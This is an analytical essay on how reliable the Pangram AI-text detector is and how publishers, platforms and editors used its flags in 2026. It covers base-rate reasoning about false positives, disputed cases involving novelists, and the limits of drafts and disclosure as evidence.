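People easily confuse the two probabilities. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, VeryFinePrint (2026) takes a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. In the fourth row, which uses that rate, the chance is about 1 in 92. It would be 1 in 10,000 only if models had written slightly more than half of the texts.

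The prevalence of AI text can differ greatly even between groups on one website. The discussion site LessWrong uses Pangram to enforce its policy on AI text, especially for new users' first posts. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026) sampled 160 posts from 2026, half by new users and half by established users. Pangram flagged 74% of the new users' posts and 6% of the established users' posts. It flagged none of 1,226 passages from before 2020, which Ruby picked because they seemed likely to confuse Pangram.

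The detector flagged none of the 1,226 passages, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.24%. At that rate, up to 4% of the flags on established users would be wrong (0.24 ÷ 6), compared with less than 0.1% of those on new users. These figures are rough because the 6% is only about five posts, but a flag is clearly weaker evidence against an established user than against a new one.

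The false positive rate also has to be measured on the kind of writing the detector will judge. The independent figure of 0.01% for Pangram 4 comes from web pages, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gave the detector at most 750 words of each. A 100,000-word novel contains about 400 segments of 250 words. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of such segments, independently of each other, about 4% of human novels would have at least one flagged segment. A publisher that treats any flagged segment as proof therefore has a much higher error rate than the detector has on a single segment.

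The share of wrong flags also depends on which labels count as a flag. When Isley and colleagues included Pangram's "mixed" label, the false positive rate was 2.8% in the worst year. At that rate, if 10 of 1,000 texts were AI-written, about three quarters of the flags would be wrong.

A publisher could measure its own false positive rate by running the detector on manuscripts of the same genre from before ChatGPT. VeryFinePrint, who moderates a community for romance readers, did something similar with many stories from RoyalRoad, a site for web fiction, and the detector flagged none of those published before ChatGPT.

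### How people used flags in 2026

In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel its author had self-published in February 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette made the decision a day after The New York Times gave it evidence that the book was AI-generated, and said it had carried out a thorough review. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that the company also withdrew the British edition after concluding that AI had generated large parts of the text. Dunne, in *Major publisher Hachette pulls horror novel 'Shy Girl' over AI allegations*, adds that a detection program rated the book 78% AI-generated.

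In Briefly's *Hachette pulls horror novel Shy Girl after suspected AI use*, the novelist denies using AI herself and says that an acquaintance she had hired used AI tools. Her account is compatible with the detector's result, because a detector analyzes only the text and can't identify who prompted the model. A publisher may reasonably refuse such a book whoever was responsible, but the result does not prove that the novelist deceived anyone.

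The newsletter platform Substack gave its readers access to Pangram on 21 July. Its chief executive, Best (2026), explains in *Against Claudefishing* that readers can scan any post or comment of more than 100 words published from that day on. Only the person who asks for a scan sees the result. Writers can scan their drafts, remove scans they believe are mistaken and add a statement called "How I make this". Best objects to readers unknowingly giving their attention to text with no human thought behind it, not to AI use as such. He acknowledges that Pangram is not perfect and cannot measure how much care went into a text.

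The right to remove a scan protects writers only if readers don't hold its removal against them. In November, the newsletter publisher Dworkin (2026) told readers that a writer who switches off the scan usually does so only "to hide the score", which a writer who had received a false positive would also want to do.

Later that month, a British literary agent withdrew a debut novel that publishers in several countries had bought or were considering. In a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt shared on Substack, the agent explained that a UK publisher had run the manuscript through Pangram and found signs of AI generation. The author had shown the agent eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans. The author admits using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denies using a language model for her prose. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used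 AI to write book* reports a statement in which she repeated her denial. The agent dropped her and cancelled the deals anyway.

The letter does not give Pangram's score or the share of the book that Pangram flagged, so nobody outside the case can judge whether the result fits heavy chatbot use or a grammar tool that changed more than the author realised.

Before sending out the novel, the agent had also run parts of it through two other AI checkers, and both labelled them human. How much this helps the author depends on how often those checkers miss AI text. If a checker labels 99% of human texts and 30% of AI texts as human, a "human" result is only 3.3 to 1 evidence for the author (99 ÷ 30). The flag in the fourth row of the table is 9,000 to 1 evidence against the author. A second detector is more useful when it is the better of the two. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*,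 an open detector wrongly flagged 1,593 web pages, and Pangram flagged none of them.

### The case for screening

Editors who use detectors can't interview every author about how they work when a magazine receives 2,000 submissions a month. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 the number had doubled, and the magazine had to close to submissions temporarily. Its editor, Neil Clarke, blames AI text and estimates that his workload has grown by 30%.

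Undisclosed AI text has reached established publications too. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) cites a University of Maryland study that ran Pangram on 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and found AI text in more than 9% of them. The estimate comes from the detector itself, but even a false positive rate of 1% would account for only about a ninth of the flagged articles.

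Measured error rates also support the editors, including for text that is neither purely human nor purely AI. NPR reports a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on academic papers. Pangram, the most consistent, recognised AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI text, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from AI text. With only 40 papers of each kind, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 98%.

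The publishing consultant Friedman (2026) argues in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that many complaints about accuracy come from people who test short passages or use detectors other than Pangram. With a whole book, an editor can see whether Pangram flags one paragraph or most of the chapters. Friedman suggests that the editor could then ask the author how AI was involved, which is a better use of a flag than treating it as the final answer.

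Editors also reject most submissions without having to prove anything. The literary agent McKean (2026), in *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, expects almost no agents to use detectors, and would turn down a new writer's manuscript if it seemed AI-written. Clarke does not screen submissions with detectors, but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He thinks suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting without accusing protects writers' reputations, but a writer who loses a sale to a false positive may never find out and so cannot challenge it. Once a publisher has signed a contract or an accusation has become public, a mistake harms the writer much more, so the evidence should be stronger.

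### A passage and the essay around it

Critics object that writers cannot defend themselves against a verdict that comes without reasons. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (July 2026), deBoer wrote that a reader had accused him of using AI in an old essay. He says he never uses it for writing or editing. Pangram labelled the suspicious section, about 300 words, 100% AI with high confidence. It labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, 100% human, also with high confidence. He could also split the section into pieces that Pangram labelled 100% human.

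In another test, deBoer took 239 words he had written in 2017 and added 71 from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's words made up 23% of the text, but Pangram labelled it 100% AI.

Pangram's founder replied that version 3.3 judged segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and labelled a whole segment as AI if it showed major signs of AI writing. A text of 310 words can fit in one segment, so its result may have to be 0% or 100%. In the full essay, the segments probably began and ended in different places and mixed the suspicious section with the text around it. The founder agreed this was confusing and said the next version would change it. Pangram has since released version 4, which deBoer's tests do not cover.

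The explanation doesn't show which label was right. The whole essay gives the detector more text, but deBoer found that he could hide AI passages in a long human essay and still get a result of 100% human. A clean result for a 5,000-word essay is therefore weak evidence that a particular 300-word passage in it is human, and a flag on a passage that short is also weak evidence that it is AI-generated.

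In about fifteen minutes, deBoer wrote a hundred words that Pangram labelled as 100% AI. Pangram's founder compares this to carrying a gun-shaped object through an airport scanner. He has a point, because a deliberate trick doesn't show how often ordinary writers trigger the detector. But deBoer replies that some people naturally write in the style he imitated. If so, the detector will repeatedly flag the same people by mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag two texts by the same person once in a million cases. If it always flags one writer in a thousand and never flags the others, it will wrongly flag both texts for one writer in a thousand, and the second flag will add no evidence to the first.

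A flag is also weaker evidence when the accuser has checked many texts. deBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT's release. At a false positive rate of 0.19%, which he attributes to Pangram, he could expect two or three false flags. At 0.01%, the chance of at least one would still be 11%. Somebody who scans a whole archive and publishes only the flagged post makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

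People can be just as selective about whose writing they check. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) describes a novel about a Haitian migrant that lost its place on the shortlist for the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, after an anonymous account posted Pangram results for it. Other detectors gave conflicting results, and the author denies using AI. The prize's academy then had the other 15 shortlisted novels checked, and its president said they had passed except for "a few ridiculous dregs", without naming the books. De Vignemont argues that the accusers wanted to discredit an immigrant author for political reasons. Their motives don't affect whether the flag was correct, but they did influence whose book came under suspicion first.

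### Writers who change their style

Fear of being flagged affects even people who have never used a chatbot for their writing. NPR interviewed a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience. A prospective client had run her sample through several detectors and hired somebody else, though the client says she chose based on experience and fit. The ghostwriter now avoids em dashes and some sentence constructions, and sometimes leaves out commas to make her text look more human. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes a journalist who runs all his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to pass its check.

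Such changes make writing worse without making it more honest. They can also make a clean result on a published text less informative. A person who used a chatbot can scan a draft, rewrite the flagged sentences and scan it again, just as the journalist does with his own prose, and readers won't know how many versions came before the published one. Substack's decision to let writers scan their drafts spares some of them a false accusation, but it also makes this kind of rewriting easier.

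### Drafts, version history and disclosure

Friedman doubts that an accused writer's natural defence, showing how the text came about, proves much. A novelist who is stuck can upload notes, character sketches and an unfinished manuscript to a chatbot, then work with it through many rounds of revision. That novelist would have a notebook and eleven drafts, just as someone who wrote without a chatbot might, and good notes would help the chatbot produce a better book.

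Drafts can be evidence that an author wrote a novel alone, even though they don't prove it. Suppose 80% of authors who wrote a novel alone could produce a long series of drafts, as could 40% of those who let a chatbot write much of the prose. Producing the drafts would then double the odds that the author wrote the novel alone. That is far too little to outweigh a reliable flag, but it could matter when the flag is weak, for example when it concerns only one short passage.

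The contents of the drafts are more informative than their number. If a flagged passage appears word for word in a file from before ChatGPT, the flag is almost certainly wrong. If chapters that looked human in one draft are flagged in a later one, an editor could ask what happened in between. A time-stamped version history, which McKean points out many writers already have, can show whether a chapter grew over several weeks or appeared all at once. It is harder to fake than a notebook, though someone could retype a chatbot's text slowly.

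Early files can also count against a writer. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that Boréal, the Canadian publisher of the Goncourt novel, ended its relationship with the author after an outside analysis found traces of AI in the metadata of some files. Metadata is information that software stores with a file, such as its date and the program that created it. Unlike a detector's flag, it does not depend on style, but it may show only that somebody opened an AI tool, perhaps for research or translation. Boréal said it could not establish exactly how AI was used and that there might never be a definitive answer.

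Asking writers directly would be simpler, but they may not agree with the detector about what counts as AI writing. Ronacher (2026) observes in *Interpreting Pangram* that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often see their posts labelled 100% AI, although they don't think of them that way. McKean would allow chatbots for research but not for editorial feedback, even if the author then writes every sentence alone. A detector that examines wording could easily miss such feedback, and it might flag a translation of a book that its author wrote without help. Because "no AI" means different things to different people, a contract or submission form has to name the permitted uses.

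Whether writers disclose AI use also depends on what happens to those who do. McKean's submission form asks whether the writer used AI, and anyone who answers yes cannot submit. Someone who asked a chatbot for comments on a plot has a strong reason to answer no, and a scan of the finished prose would probably not reveal the chatbot's help.
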